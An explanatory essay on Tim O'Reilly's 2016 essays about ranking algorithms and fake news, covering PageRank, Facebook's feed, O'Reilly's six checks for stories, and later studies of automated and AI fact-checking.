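# Tim O'Reilly's 2016 essays on news-ranking algorithms and fake news

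## November 2016: the case for better algorithms instead of editors

Tim O'Reilly is the founder of O'Reilly Media, which publishes technical books and runs technology conferences. In November and December 2016, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, he published two essays about fake news, which then meant false stories that their makers presented as news for money or political effect. In both, he wrote about ranking algorithms, the software that companies such as Facebook and Google use to score items and decide which ones people see first, further down or not at all. O'Reilly wanted the companies to redesign that software rather than hire editors to judge stories one by one.

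### The dispute after the election

BuzzFeed News compared the engagement (shares, reactions and comments) that false and genuine election stories drew on Facebook. In the last three months of the campaign, the 20 most successful false stories drew 8,711,000 engagements, while the 20 most successful stories from 19 major news sites drew 7,367,000. Earlier in the year, the major outlets had been well ahead. Ending the Fed, a site whose domain was registered in March 2016, produced four of the ten most successful false stories, including a report that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump.

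The comparison covers only the top of each list. A Facebook spokesman objected that the top stories were "a tiny fraction of the total", and the reporters warned that engagement is not the same as traffic and that their searches could have missed other hoaxes. According to Stanford News' *Stanford study examines fake news and the 2016 presidential election*, the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow found that people had shared fabricated pro-Trump stories 30 million times in the three months before the vote, but that only 14 percent of Americans relied on social media as their most important source of election coverage. This evidence does not settle whether false stories changed votes, but O'Reilly's argument requires only that hoaxes reached a great many people through Facebook's own software.

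In an interview at the Techonomy conference, transcribed by Poynter (2016), Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on Facebook had influenced the election. He said voters decide based on their lived experience. A few days later, in a post that Morris (2016) reported in *Zuckerberg Responds to Accusations that Facebook Influenced the Election*, he said that more than 99% of what people see is authentic. He still thought it "extremely unlikely" that hoaxes had changed the result, but he promised better tools for users to flag them. Facebook had offered such a tool since January 2015, and its ranking algorithm already took the reports into account, with little apparent effect. Zuckerberg also acknowledged the main problem with flags, which is that people use them against true stories they disagree with. He still wanted Facebook to be "extremely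 cautious" about becoming an arbiter of truth.

Facebook had a recent reason for caution, because earlier in 2016 critics had accused the human curators of its Trending Topics section of removing conservative-leaning stories. Facebook automated the section in August, but this did not keep hoaxes out. BuzzFeed News noted that in the same month Facebook promoted as a top trending item a false report by Ending the Fed that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly.

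### Ranked feeds and links

A timeline shows posts in chronological order, while in a ranked feed, software chooses which posts to show and in what order. Lars Backstrom, then the engineer in charge of ranking at Facebook, explained the difference to reporters in 2013. According to Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*, the median user had about 1,500 potential stories a day, and the news feed showed about 300 of them. The software gave each post a score that estimated how much it would interest the user, based on factors such as the user's relationship to the person posting and what the user had liked before.

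Backstrom also described how Facebook judged changes to the ranking. One change, "story bumping", moved older posts back up if the user had not scrolled far enough to see them. Facebook tried it on 80 percent of its employees, and likes, comments and shares on friends' posts rose by 5 percent, so Facebook went ahead with the change. Another experiment put a single user's posts in chronological order, whatever their scores. Engagement fell, and the engineers started over. The Next Web (2013) quoted a post in which Backstrom said that whenever Facebook stopped ranking and went back to chronological order, people read fewer stories and liked and commented less.

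Google had met the problem of choice earlier, on the open web. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described the prototype they built as doctoral students at Stanford in the late 1990s. The alternatives they saw were keyword matching, which returned a lot of junk, and directories that people maintained by hand, such as Yahoo!'s. They thought the directories good on popular topics but subjective, expensive, slow to improve and unable to cover obscure subjects. Their own answer, PageRank, borrowed from the study of academic citations. It treats a link to a page as a citation of it, and gives more weight to links from pages that themselves have many good links. The score of a page A is

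PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

where T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links going out from page T, and d is a constant that Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. Each page in effect divides its score among the pages it links to. A page with a score of 6 and three outgoing links adds 0.85 × 2, or 1.7, to the score of each page it points to; the same page with sixty links would add only 0.085 to each. Since every score depends on other scores, the computer begins with a guess and repeats the sum until the numbers settle. At no point does it need to read the text of any page.

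### O'Reilly's argument

"Media in the Age of Algorithms" appeared within days of Zuckerberg's post; O'Reilly Media dates the version on its own site 16 November 2016. This account of the essay draws on a published excerpt, a quotation in the second essay, and the chapter of the same name in O'Reilly's 2017 book *WTF?*, so points found only in the chapter are dated 2017.

In *Media in the Age of Algorithms*, O'Reilly starts with the ranked feed, writing that Facebook became "a gatekeeper and a guide" once it stopped treating the feed as a timeline and began to curate it. In June 2016, according to Fortune (2016), Facebook had said it was "not in the business of picking which issues the world should read about". But a company that shows 300 posts out of 1,500 is picking, even if nobody there has an opinion about the issues. O'Reilly did not fault Facebook for this. He wrote that ranking was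 its job and that it had better make doing it well a priority.

O'Reilly also disagreed with the critics who wanted Facebook to weed out the bad stories. He argued that Google had spent nearly two decades ranking huge numbers of pages that anyone could publish, without judging what the pages said. "The 'truth signal' is in the metadata, not the data," he wrote. Metadata here means information about an item, such as its age, its source and who links to it. Brin and Page had a similar notion, "external meta information", which they defined as information that can be inferred about a document but is not contained in it. Their examples include the reputation of the source, how often it updates, how many people use it and who cites it.

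If good signals of this kind exist, human judgment can be, as O'Reilly puts it in O'Reilly Media's online text of the 2017 chapter, "applied to the design of a system, not to each specific result". An editor who finds that the story about the pope is false takes it down and waits for the next hoax. A designer looks for what the story has in common with other hoaxes (perhaps a site that nobody had heard of in February), changes how much that feature counts, and checks how the change affects the rest of the feed. The essay's summary line at O'Reilly Media recommends that companies share data and best practices, because bad sites try to game the whole industry. O'Reilly did not describe the particular checks a computer might run until his December essay.

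O'Reilly accepted that such a system will still let false stories through. His November essay gives designers the more modest aim of making "results robust in the face of error", a phrase that O'Reilly (2016) quotes in *How I detect fake news*. The 2017 chapter illustrates this aim with a story he heard from Michael Marder, a physicist at the University of Texas. In 1953 the de Havilland Comet, a British jet airliner, seemed ready to dominate commercial flight. Then one crashed, and the airline blamed the pilot and the weather. A year later a second crashed in clear conditions. After a two-month investigation the manufacturer announced that it had dealt with every imaginable cause, but within days a third plane came down. The cause was metal fatigue. Tiny cracks ran throughout the structure, and no amount of care could prevent them. As O'Reilly tells it, de Havilland had tried to make a plane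 strong enough to resist cracking, while Boeing designed planes in which cracks could form but could not spread far enough to break the aircraft.

In O'Reilly's comparison with aircraft design, a false post is like a crack in the metal, and the failure to prevent is its spread to a million people. This implies that Facebook should measure how far hoaxes spread and worry less about how many exist. That seems right, and it is probably the most useful idea in the essay. But the comparison makes the platforms' task look easier than it is. Unlike metal, people who earn money from hoaxes adapt when the design changes. It is also easier to agree that a plane has crashed than that a post is false. O'Reilly conceded part of this in 2017, saying that an aircraft designer's goals are simple (stay aloft, go faster, use less fuel), while many of the problems in search are "far less rigorous".

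The last part of O'Reilly's argument concerns what the software is designed to increase, which he called its fitness function in 2017. People who search Google want to find an answer and leave. If they find it quickly, they are happy, and generally the advertisers are too. A news feed designed to increase engagement has no such natural stopping point. Time spent on the site may be good for advertisers without being good for users or for what the chapter calls "seekers of truth", and Facebook may have gone in the wrong direction by pursuing it. Backstrom's 2013 account fits this well, since a fall in engagement was enough for a chronological experiment to be sent back for rework.

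The favourable half of the contrast is weaker than O'Reilly made it. Brin and Page themselves expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they doubted that a search engine that sold advertisements to phone companies could justify showing it. They had also noticed that a major search engine did not return an airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline's name, and that the airline had bought an expensive advertisement for that query. They reasoned that better results reduce the need for advertisements. A search engine can serve both users and advertisers, but only if the people who run it keep choosing to do so.

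### Metadata, truth and editorial judgment

O'Reilly's claim about metadata only partly described Google, even at the start. Brin and Page's prototype combined PageRank with a relevance score, computed from the words on the page and their position, size and distance from one another. O'Reilly could accept this, since relevance is not truth. A 2025 court record from the US government's antitrust case against Google is harder to reconcile with his claim. Judge Amit Mehta described how the company scores pages, and PPC Land reports that PageRank is only one element in a larger measure of quality. Briefly's *Court Documents On Google Search Index, Spam Score, PageRank & Glue* quotes the further statement that "most of Google's quality signal is derived from the webpage itself". The record describes Google some years after the essay. A signal derived from the page also need not measure whether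 its claims are true, but the distinction between metadata and data is still much less clear than O'Reilly made it.

A deeper problem is that links measure reputation rather than accuracy, as Google's own researchers had shown the year before. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) used software to extract 2.8 billion simple statements from the web, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", and jointly estimated which statements were true and which sites tended to get them right. They compared these accuracy scores with PageRank for 2,000 random websites and found the two "almost orthogonal", meaning that one barely predicts the other. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers also checked by hand 100 sites with very high accuracy scores and judged 85 of them trustworthy,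 but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5.

This result supports O'Reilly's case for using software, because no editor could check 2.8 billion statements. But the software of Dong and colleagues finds its truth signal by reading what pages assert, which O'Reilly said Google did not need to do. Their method also suits settled facts, such as birthplaces, far better than an hour-old rumour.

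Facebook had a more practical problem with borrowing from Google. O'Reilly acknowledged in 2017 that much of what people post there is either native to the platform or a picture separated from its source, so it lacks many of the signals Google relies on, such as the web's link structure. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) suggests a substitute, which is to connect news sites that people share in the same chats. Reliable sites cluster together, as do unreliable ones, and this pattern carries information about reliability independently of the sites' content. That is good evidence for the metadata claim in a setting without PageRank. However, it concerns whole sites, and a site's neighbours cannot show whether a particular story is true.

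Someone also has to choose the signals an algorithm uses. *CRED-1* (2026), an open dataset of credibility scores for websites, makes these choices unusually easy to see because its formula is public. Half the weight goes to a category, such as "fake", "satire" or "reliable". Popularity gets 5 percent, and so does age, which counts in full only after 20 years. Ending the Fed was about eight months old on election day. Under these weights, its newness would have lowered its score by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a designer who considered newness the best warning sign would have ranked it much lower. Satire scores 0.3, below "mixed" at 0.5. One of the false stories BuzzFeed News examined, with nearly 380,000 engagements, reported that Barack Obama would refuse to leave office if Trump won; its publisher insisted that the site was satirical. An editor would have to decide whether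 that story was a joke or a hoax, and the designers of *CRED-1* made the same kind of decision for all satire at once when they gave it a single score.

The choice of measure can change the answer even when everyone involved is careful. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compares the sources behind Google's AI-written summaries with those on the first page of ordinary results. The summaries' sources scored as slightly more credible on measures that draw on ratings of news sites. A measure based on the links among news sites did not reproduce that gap and leaned slightly the other way. The differences are tiny.

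American law has moved towards treating this kind of curation as editorial. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court described selecting, organising and presenting other people's speech as "expressive activity of its own" and referred to "editorial choices", in a passage quoted by EFF, a digital rights group. The ruling may not cover every ranked feed. McBrien (2024, *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*) reads it as mainly covering curation that enforces a platform's own content rules. If so, a platform that demotes hoaxes under a published policy would look more like an editor in law than one that ranks posts by what people are likely to click.

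O'Reilly acknowledged in 2017 that "there is human judgment involved" in ranking by algorithm. One argument for using that judgment to design the system, rather than to decide on individual stories, is that a general rule can be tested in ways a single decision can't. Brin and Page had built such a test into their prototype. Trusted users rated search results, the system saved the ratings, and engineers could see how any change to the ranking affected all the earlier searches. A rule also treats two sites with the same features alike, whatever their politics. The lack of that assurance had caused the controversy over Trending Topics.

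I would not be surprised, a Facebook executive might have answered, if the even rule produced a very uneven result.

All but three of the 20 false stories on BuzzFeed News's list were openly pro-Trump or anti-Clinton, although Zuckerberg had asked at Techonomy why anyone would expect fake news on one side and not the other. An accurate rule would have demoted far more stories on that side, and users who saw only the outcome would have had to take its fairness on trust. Facebook gave them limited means of checking. Zuckerberg said at the same event that the company publishes every new signal it adds. But O'Reilly recounts in the 2017 chapter that when Facebook cracked down on misleading headlines, Adam Mosseri, who ran the news feed, declined to release the guidelines defining them, because spammers would study the document and find a way around it.

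## December 2016: how a computer might check a story

"How I Detect Fake News", published on 7 December 2016, begins with an email from O'Reilly's brother, a big Trump fan who often sent him articles from right-wing media. The email contained an image of two maps of the United States, one labelled as the 2016 election result and the other as the 2013 crime rate. The maps looked much alike, so a reader would naturally conclude that crime is worst where people vote Democratic.

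O'Reilly looked on Snopes, a site that checks internet rumours, and found *Do Maps Show High Crime Rates Where Democrats Vote?* (2016). The supposed crime map, made by Mark Newman of the University of Michigan, actually showed the 2012 election results, and the other was an incomplete map of the 2016 results. The Facebook page that posted the pair on 11 November deleted it after learning of the mistake, but the image kept circulating. The trick has continued on X, where a user pointed out in a note, preserved in Birdwatch Archive (2024), that another "crime map" was really the 2016 election result without its party labels.

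O'Reilly then searched for genuine figures. He found Business Insider's *9 Maps That Show How Americans Commit Crime* (2013), saw that it credited the FBI's Uniform Crime Report, and confirmed on the FBI's site that the numbers matched. His point was that these steps took no special insight and a program could follow them too, whereas people arguing about Facebook's responsibilities assumed that only humans could tell true from false.

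The steps showed that the image was fake, but they did not settle whether the claim behind it was true. The hoax compared counties, while Business Insider gives rates for whole states, from 123 violent crimes per 100,000 people in Maine to 644 in Tennessee. A state's average hides the difference between its cities and its countryside. Snopes granted the claim "a morsel of truth", because areas with high Democratic turnout do have more crime, though population density has more to do with this than politics. A program would have to distinguish between checking the image and checking the claim.

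### The six checks

O'Reilly turned his search into six questions that a program could apply to any story, most of them about where the story's information comes from. Undark's *Education and Automation* describes a different approach that researchers were trying at the time. A Canadian team's software looked for patterns of language typical of deception. In 2015 it succeeded with 63 percent of news items, while people detect lies about 54 percent of the time.

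The easiest check is whether the story cites any sources. A program can look for links, named documents and named people, and treat the story as slightly more suspect if it finds none. O'Reilly noted that a missing source does not prove a story false. Language models can now do this sorting in bulk. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, used one to classify the answers that Grok, the AI assistant on X, gave to users who asked whether a post was true. Only 30.4 percent of the answers named a source or gave a link, and another 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches. Most of the answers would therefore fail O'Reilly's first check.

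A citation also has to be real. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a test in which 13 language models, with online search switched on, judged 100 references, half of them invalid. Their average accuracy was 38 percent, worse than tossing a coin. The best model reached 56 percent by calling nearly everything fake. It rejected all 50 invalid references but also 44 of the 50 valid ones.

Next, the program has to read the source and check whether it says what the story claims. O'Reilly thought computers were much better at this than humans, since few people trace a chain of sources to its origin. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) breaks the job into three steps. The program first checks whether the cited page opens, which needs no language model. A model then decides whether the page is relevant and, separately, whether it supports the claim. In one example, a claim said that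 a Taylor series, which writes a function as a sum of terms, is a finite sum. The cited page was relevant but defined the sum as infinite, so the citation failed.

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) measured how well software does the last step. They tested their company's system, which combines the answers of three models, on 29,320 claims, each with a source document and a human judgment of whether the document supported it. The system scored 79.5 percent on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, matching the best published system. Two of the three models, working alone, accepted about 89 percent of the supported claims but rejected only about 67 percent of the unsupported ones. O'Reilly was half right, because a computer will open every link, which no reader does, but these models still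 miss about a third of the bad citations.

To judge whether a source is authoritative, O'Reilly returned to the metadata he had praised in November, such as a site's age and the links to it. He thought an algorithm could use this metadata to identify the FBI as an authority, without the background knowledge people use. A program can now ask a language model instead, but models tend to rate obscure sources as unreliable. In examples from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), the model Llama rated the Witney Gazette's website only medium because the site appeared to be a local news site with a narrow scope. The human reviewers whose ratings served as the standard had rated it high. Llama correctly rated another site low, but only because it could find no information about the site.

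Reputation also has a political side. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) looked at the sources that OpenAI's search-equipped models cited when checking political claims. Most had high reliability ratings, and they leaned left, as measured by who shares them on Twitter. The lean persisted when the researchers left out PolitiFact, the fact-checking site the models cited most. The researchers could not say whether the cause was bias in the software or a real link between accuracy and political leaning.

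O'Reilly's fourth check, whether the sources support the account, came from a story he had been ready to believe. In November 2016 the vice-president-elect, Mike Pence, went to see the musical *Hamilton*, and the Huffington Post ran the headline "Mike Pence Gets 'Booed Like Crazy' at 'Hamilton'". In the video embedded in the story, O'Reilly saw that many people cheered, and the most obvious boo seemed to come from whoever was holding the camera. The New York Times's description matched the video closely. To detect that the Huffington Post's headline didn't, a program would have to separate cheers from boos on a noisy recording, estimate how many people made each, and compare the result with the words "like crazy". O'Reilly admitted that this might be at the limit of what computers could then do.

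The right answer is not obvious. Data & Society's *Fake News Is Not the Only Problem* discusses the same headline and embedded video, and says the video "makes it seem like" Pence was booed like crazy. Only another video, from ABC, suggested otherwise. In it, Pence himself says there were some cheers and some boos. Two careful viewers thus disagreed about whether the source matched the story, though both thought the headline was misleading.

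Software has passed the limit O'Reilly described. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran a system on X that writes explanatory notes on posts and can handle images and video as well as text. The clearest results are for still images, though these are charts, which are much less ambiguous than a theatre audience. *SciTrue* (2026) reports on models that check scientific claims against tables and figures, using the F1 score, which combines the share of cases a system finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.3 out of 100 and did almost as well with figures as with tables, while some smaller models did more than 10 points worse with figures.

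Fifth, O'Reilly wanted software to look for independent accounts, as reporters do when they refuse to run a story on one person's word. The Huffington Post had taken its phrase from a tweet. O'Reilly asked how many other people in the audience had tweeted about booing, and how many about cheering. A program can count such posts quickly. Checking that they are independent is harder, because fifty sites that copy one tweet still rely on one witness. The program has to work out who copied whom, perhaps from shared wording, links and times of publication. Hobbs and Hinson's system counts evidence with a common origin only once. But they turned off the weighing of multiple sources for their benchmark, so their results do not show how well it works.

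Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, turned the fact-checking guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse into instructions for AI agents, including steps for judging whether sources are independent. With these instructions, four models searching a fixed collection of documents correctly labelled 69 to 77 percent of 491 claims, a gain of 2 to 5 points. Three models searching the open web correctly labelled 47 to 63 percent of 199 other claims. The instructions also made the agents stricter. Without them, an agent accepted the claim that 52 percent of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas, because it had found estimates of 53 to 54 percent. With them, the agent found a 2020 speech in which President Buhari gave the 52 percent figure, saw no statistics supporting it, and answered that the evidence was insufficient. The benchmark counted this as an error,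 though many human editors would have agreed with the agent.

The last check is whether the story's numbers make sense. O'Reilly's complaint was about maps that show the number of crimes without regard to how many people live in a place. Suppose, to invent an example, that a city of 5 million people records 20,000 crimes in a year and a rural county of 10,000 people records 60. By totals, the city looks more than 300 times worse. Dividing by population reverses the order:

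City: 20,000 ÷ 5,000,000 × 100,000 = 400 crimes per 100,000 people

County: 60 ÷ 10,000 × 100,000 = 600 crimes per 100,000 people

A program can easily do the division, but it first has the harder job of noticing that a population figure is missing, finding the right one for the same place and year, and deciding what comparison the story is making. This check would not have worked on the maps O'Reilly's brother sent, because they contained no crime figures. Snopes exposed them by finding out where the pictures came from. To do the same, a program would have to search for earlier versions of an image, which O'Reilly mentions only in passing.

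*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) describes an entry in an annual fact-checking contest, for a task on claims that contain numbers or dates. The system used a small model to choose among several lines of reasoning about each claim. Its F1 score was 88.8 for false claims, 72.4 for true ones and only 12.7 for claims on which the evidence conflicts. A larger model would probably do better, but the low score on conflicting evidence is a problem because claims like the one about crime and Democratic votes, which gives a misleading explanation for a real pattern, fall somewhere between true and false.

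### From checks to a verdict

A program that can do all six checks still has to find the evidence it needs for them. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated failures to find evidence from failures to use it. They gave 293 claims to one small model, first with a short list of passages chosen from human annotators' evidence and then with full collections, including some twenty million passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full collections. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a similar gap, with accuracy rising by 14 to 22 points when models received the correct evidence instead of what the system had retrieved.

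Errors remained even when the model had the right evidence. For the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity, the model correctly reasoned that the passage it had refuted the claim, but its verdict was "supported". An automatic rule for catching such contradictions changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

O'Reilly first looked the story up on a fact-checking site, a step that is also very effective for machines. DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models to label more than 6,000 claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models without search had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.5. With search, 46 percent of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. When the researchers gave models summaries of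 PolitiFact's articles, the best score was 0.9.

To get that last result, the models mostly had to copy the answer, because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict and the right summary was among the first six in 98 percent of searches. The test shows how well software can find and repeat a judgment that a human fact-checker has already made. O'Reilly had himself complained that Snopes, with its human editors, "can't find every fake news story", and a new hoax has no verdict to look up.

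Tests on recent news give some idea of how newer models perform. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots averaged 88.1 percent on 14 days of questions about emerging news. Gemini 3 Flash made a mistake about once in 22 questions and GPT-5 about once in seven. In *LiveFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 received 1,390 false claims along with evidence that contradicted them. It called 83 percent of the claims fake and only three claims real, and gave no verdict on the rest. Giving no verdict is much safer than calling a hoax true, although the story goes on spreading.

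People already use such systems on a large scale. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to two AI assistants on X, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren cite another result from that research, in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. This could mean that Grok is nearly as good as a professional, or that professionals disagree too much on posts like these to serve as a standard.

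### Flag, demote or suppress

O'Reilly listed three things a platform could do with a story that failed the checks. It could flag the story, with an alert reading "Are you sure you want to share it?" and a link to the reasons for suspicion. It could show the story lower down or less often, as Google does with search results. If certainty was extremely high, it could suppress the story.

O'Reilly set a low standard of proof for the program. It only had to "cast a reasonable doubt, just like a human jury", not find absolute truth. The comparison is backwards, because reasonable doubt acquits the accused in a criminal trial but counts against the story here. This may not matter much when the program flags a story, since readers who see the reasons can reject them. It matters more when the program demotes one, because few people will ever know that a story they did not see was wrongly marked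 down.

Because most stories are not hoaxes, false alarms are also more common than a reader might expect from the error rates. If 900 of the 1,000 claims in a feed were properly supported by their sources, a checker as good as the two models that Hobbs and Hinson tested alone would catch 67 of the 100 unsupported claims and wrongly flag 99 of the supported ones, so about three flags in five would be mistakes. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 mini's judgments with PolitiFact's verdicts. At the threshold the researchers chose, the model recognised 92 percent of the false and mostly false claims but only 52 percent of the true and mostly true ones. The full-sized GPT-5.4 was much better at separating the two groups.

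O'Reilly cited the spam filter as a precedent for suppression, since it removes billions of messages a day with hardly a complaint. The venture capitalist Fred Wilson made the same comparison that year in *It Is All Spam*, a post on his blog AVC. Wilson was responding to a different proposal, that news organisations should send platforms metadata about the stories they had confirmed or debunked. It reminded him of DKIM and SPF, two standards that help mail providers check whether a message comes from the domain it names. These standards are useful against forgery, but a hoax site that publishes under its own name would pass this kind of check.

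Wilson's readers pointed out a bigger difference between spam and fake news. One commenter wrote that recipients mostly do not want spam, whereas much of what people were calling fake news was ideological material that its readers had sought out. Another said that a filter can learn to recognise spam because few people click on it and almost nobody forwards it, but that people respond to false and real stories in much the same way. The same commenter also claimed that 9/11 was an inside job, which itself illustrated the demand for such material. O'Reilly's own example supports the objection, because his brother had chosen to send him the maps.

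This weakens the case for suppression more than the case for demotion. Mail providers can rely on their users to report spam and want it removed. A platform that hides a popular hoax acts against the wishes of the people who share it, and their reports and clicks will often be misleading evidence of whether the story is true. As in November, O'Reilly wanted only to limit the spread of false stories, which a platform can do by leaving a post up but no longer recommending it to strangers.

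Spam filters also depend on the kind of secrecy that Facebook wanted for its headline rules. Data & Society noted that a platform that hid its news criteria in the same way would not be open about its actions. A newspaper that has lost half its readers to a ranking change has much more standing to demand an explanation than a sender of spam does.

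## 2017 to 2026: objections, revisions and tests on real platforms

O'Reilly's essays reached readers elsewhere mainly as excerpts. The Benton Institute, which follows communications policy, carried two paragraphs of the November essay. Data Science Central, a site for data scientists, reposted three of the checks O'Reilly proposed in December. In 2017 Nieman Reports, a journalism magazine, printed an extract from O'Reilly's book *WTF?* as *Tim O'Reilly on ways to put the brakes on "fake news"*. Reviewers discussed the book as a whole. Boing Boing (2017) called it "a rare and important piece of criticism", and Inside Higher Ed read it as a counter-argument to that year's books against technology companies.

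Published criticism that names O'Reilly is hard to find. The main exception is *Facebook and Falsehood*, a January 2017 essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell, who objected that O'Reilly's plan would turn fake news into an engineering problem. He thought Silicon Valley's habit of redefining social questions this way was both its great strength and its great weakness. Facebook had just announced that it would work with fact-checking organisations, and Farrell expected little from that either. Both approaches, he wrote, "try to deal with fake news without addressing politics".

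Two months later, the researcher danah boyd (2017) made a broader case in *Google and Facebook Can't Just Make Fake News Disappear*. She argued that neither algorithms nor editors could solve the problem, because the problem is "us". Ingram (2017) took her to mean that the companies can make false stories harder to share or profit from, but cannot change how people form their beliefs. O'Reilly could accept most of this, since he wanted only to limit how far hoaxes spread. Farrell's objection is harder for him to accommodate, because someone has to decide which stories to show to fewer people, and people who disagree about politics will disagree about that too.

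### What the 2017 book added

O'Reilly brought the term "fitness function" into the argument in *WTF?*. It comes from genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, score each one with a fitness function, keep the best and vary them for the next round. Qualities that the function doesn't score can be lost over successive rounds. On this view, Facebook's software worked as designed, and the problem was that its designers had chosen engagement as the goal.

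The phrase also helped O'Reilly describe how people outside the company adapt. Chris O'Brien, a reporter at VentureBeat, told him that journalists had to choose between the most newsworthy story and the one that would attract the most attention on social media. A feed that rewards clicks therefore affects what reporters write before it ranks anything. (O'Reilly went on to apply the same idea to companies and markets.)

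His remedy, in O'Reilly Media's online text of the chapter, was to keep engagement as a goal but "add optimizations for truth". The simplest version would be a weighted sum:

score = (1 − w) × predicted engagement + w × estimated credibility

Suppose that a hoax rates 0.9 for engagement and 0.1 for credibility, and an accurate report rates 0.5 and 0.9. When w, the weight on credibility, is 0, the hoax scores 0.9 and the report 0.5. Their scores are equal when w is one third, and at one half the report scores 0.7 and the hoax 0.5. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) develops a related method, which reorders a feed by expected credibility after the platform has ranked it. Because the method does not need the platform's scores, a browser extension could apply it without the company's help.

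O'Reilly also answered a critic who wanted Google to deal with bad results directly. Carole Cadwalladr, writing in the Guardian, had typed "did the holo" into Google, which suggested "did the Holocaust happen?" and returned a list of Holocaust-denial sites. A page from the neo-Nazi site Stormfront came first. She wanted Google to stop linking to such pages immediately. O'Reilly shared her outrage but thought she had ignored the scale of the problem. According to Google, people made this search about 300 times a day, out of 5 billion searches:

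300 ÷ 5,000,000,000 = 0.00000006, or 0.000006 percent

He compared removing bad results one at a time to a game of Whac-A-Mole with billions of moles and only hundreds of hammers.

The strong part of this argument is the difficulty of finding the next bad page of results among tens of millions of other rare searches, not the tiny percentage. At 300 a day, people would make this search about 110,000 times a year, and one editor could repair its results in an afternoon. Cadwalladr found bad results that Google's software had missed. Google improved them within weeks of her articles, although its first fix did not work consistently. This fits O'Reilly's picture of engineers repairing a system, but an outsider looking at individual results had to show them where it was broken.

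O'Reilly also had an unplanned chance to test his own checks on one of Cadwalladr's articles. She wrote that Danny Sullivan, an expert on search engines, had said Google had begun to reward popular results over authoritative ones because this made more money. Other statements in the article had links, but this one did not, and the missing link proved a better guide to its accuracy than the Guardian's reputation. O'Reilly emailed Sullivan, who replied that he had not said it and had already told the newspaper so.

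Speed was another reason to doubt human review. Eric Tucker, a Trump supporter with about forty Twitter followers, posted a photograph of buses in Austin and suggested they were carrying protesters to a Trump speech. The buses were for visitors to a software company's convention. People shared the photograph 16,000 times on Twitter and 350,000 times on Facebook. Tucker later posted a copy stamped "False", which drew 29 retweets. When Facebook began to label stories "disputed" in March 2017, the fact-checkers took days to check a story.

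Krishna Bharat, who founded Google News, suggested a circuit breaker that would pause the spread of suspicious posts while people examined them. A platform that wanted to reach a decision by the time a story had 10,000 shares could have its software flag the story at 1,000. If shares doubled every 20 minutes, to take an invented rate, the reviewers would have 20 × log₂(10), or about 66 minutes. O'Reilly reported this plan with approval, although it brings back the editor who judges one story at a time, but only for stories that are spreading fast.

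O'Reilly was also more cautious about suppression in the book. He still required extremely high certainty, but added that platforms should use it rarely because it is "a slippery slope toward censorship". He was much more relaxed about demotion, since platforms have no free speech obligation to promote any particular post.

### Farrell's question and Taiwan's consultation

Farrell had also written to O'Reilly privately after reading one of his posts on fake news. He thought O'Reilly should be asking about the most plausible path to "a sustainable political compromise" rather than the best way to find truth. The compromise would be among people who disagree about the solution and may not even agree that there is a problem.

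O'Reilly replied in the 2017 chapter that technology might help with this too. His example was an online consultation that Taiwan's government held on laws and regulations, including rules for Uber. It used pol.is, a tool created by Colin Megill. Participants write one-sentence statements and vote on other people's by choosing agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to one another, so the result is a table of votes instead of a quarrel. A small invented example shows what the software does with it, with 1 for agree and −1 for disagree:

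| Participant | Uber drivers need a taxi licence | Uber may set its own fares | Passengers must have insurance cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Bo | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Carl | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dee | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Pol.is uses principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combination of columns along which the rows differ most. It first subtracts each column's average. The averages here are 0, 0 and 1, so the insurance column becomes all zeros and does not separate the participants. Ana and Bo now have (1, −1, 0), and Carl and Dee have (−1, 1, 0). The line between those two points is the main division, and the software identifies a group at each end. It then shows everyone the statements that set a group apart and the statements that all the groups support, such as the one on insurance. Participants can also watch their own positions move on a map of the groups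 as they vote.

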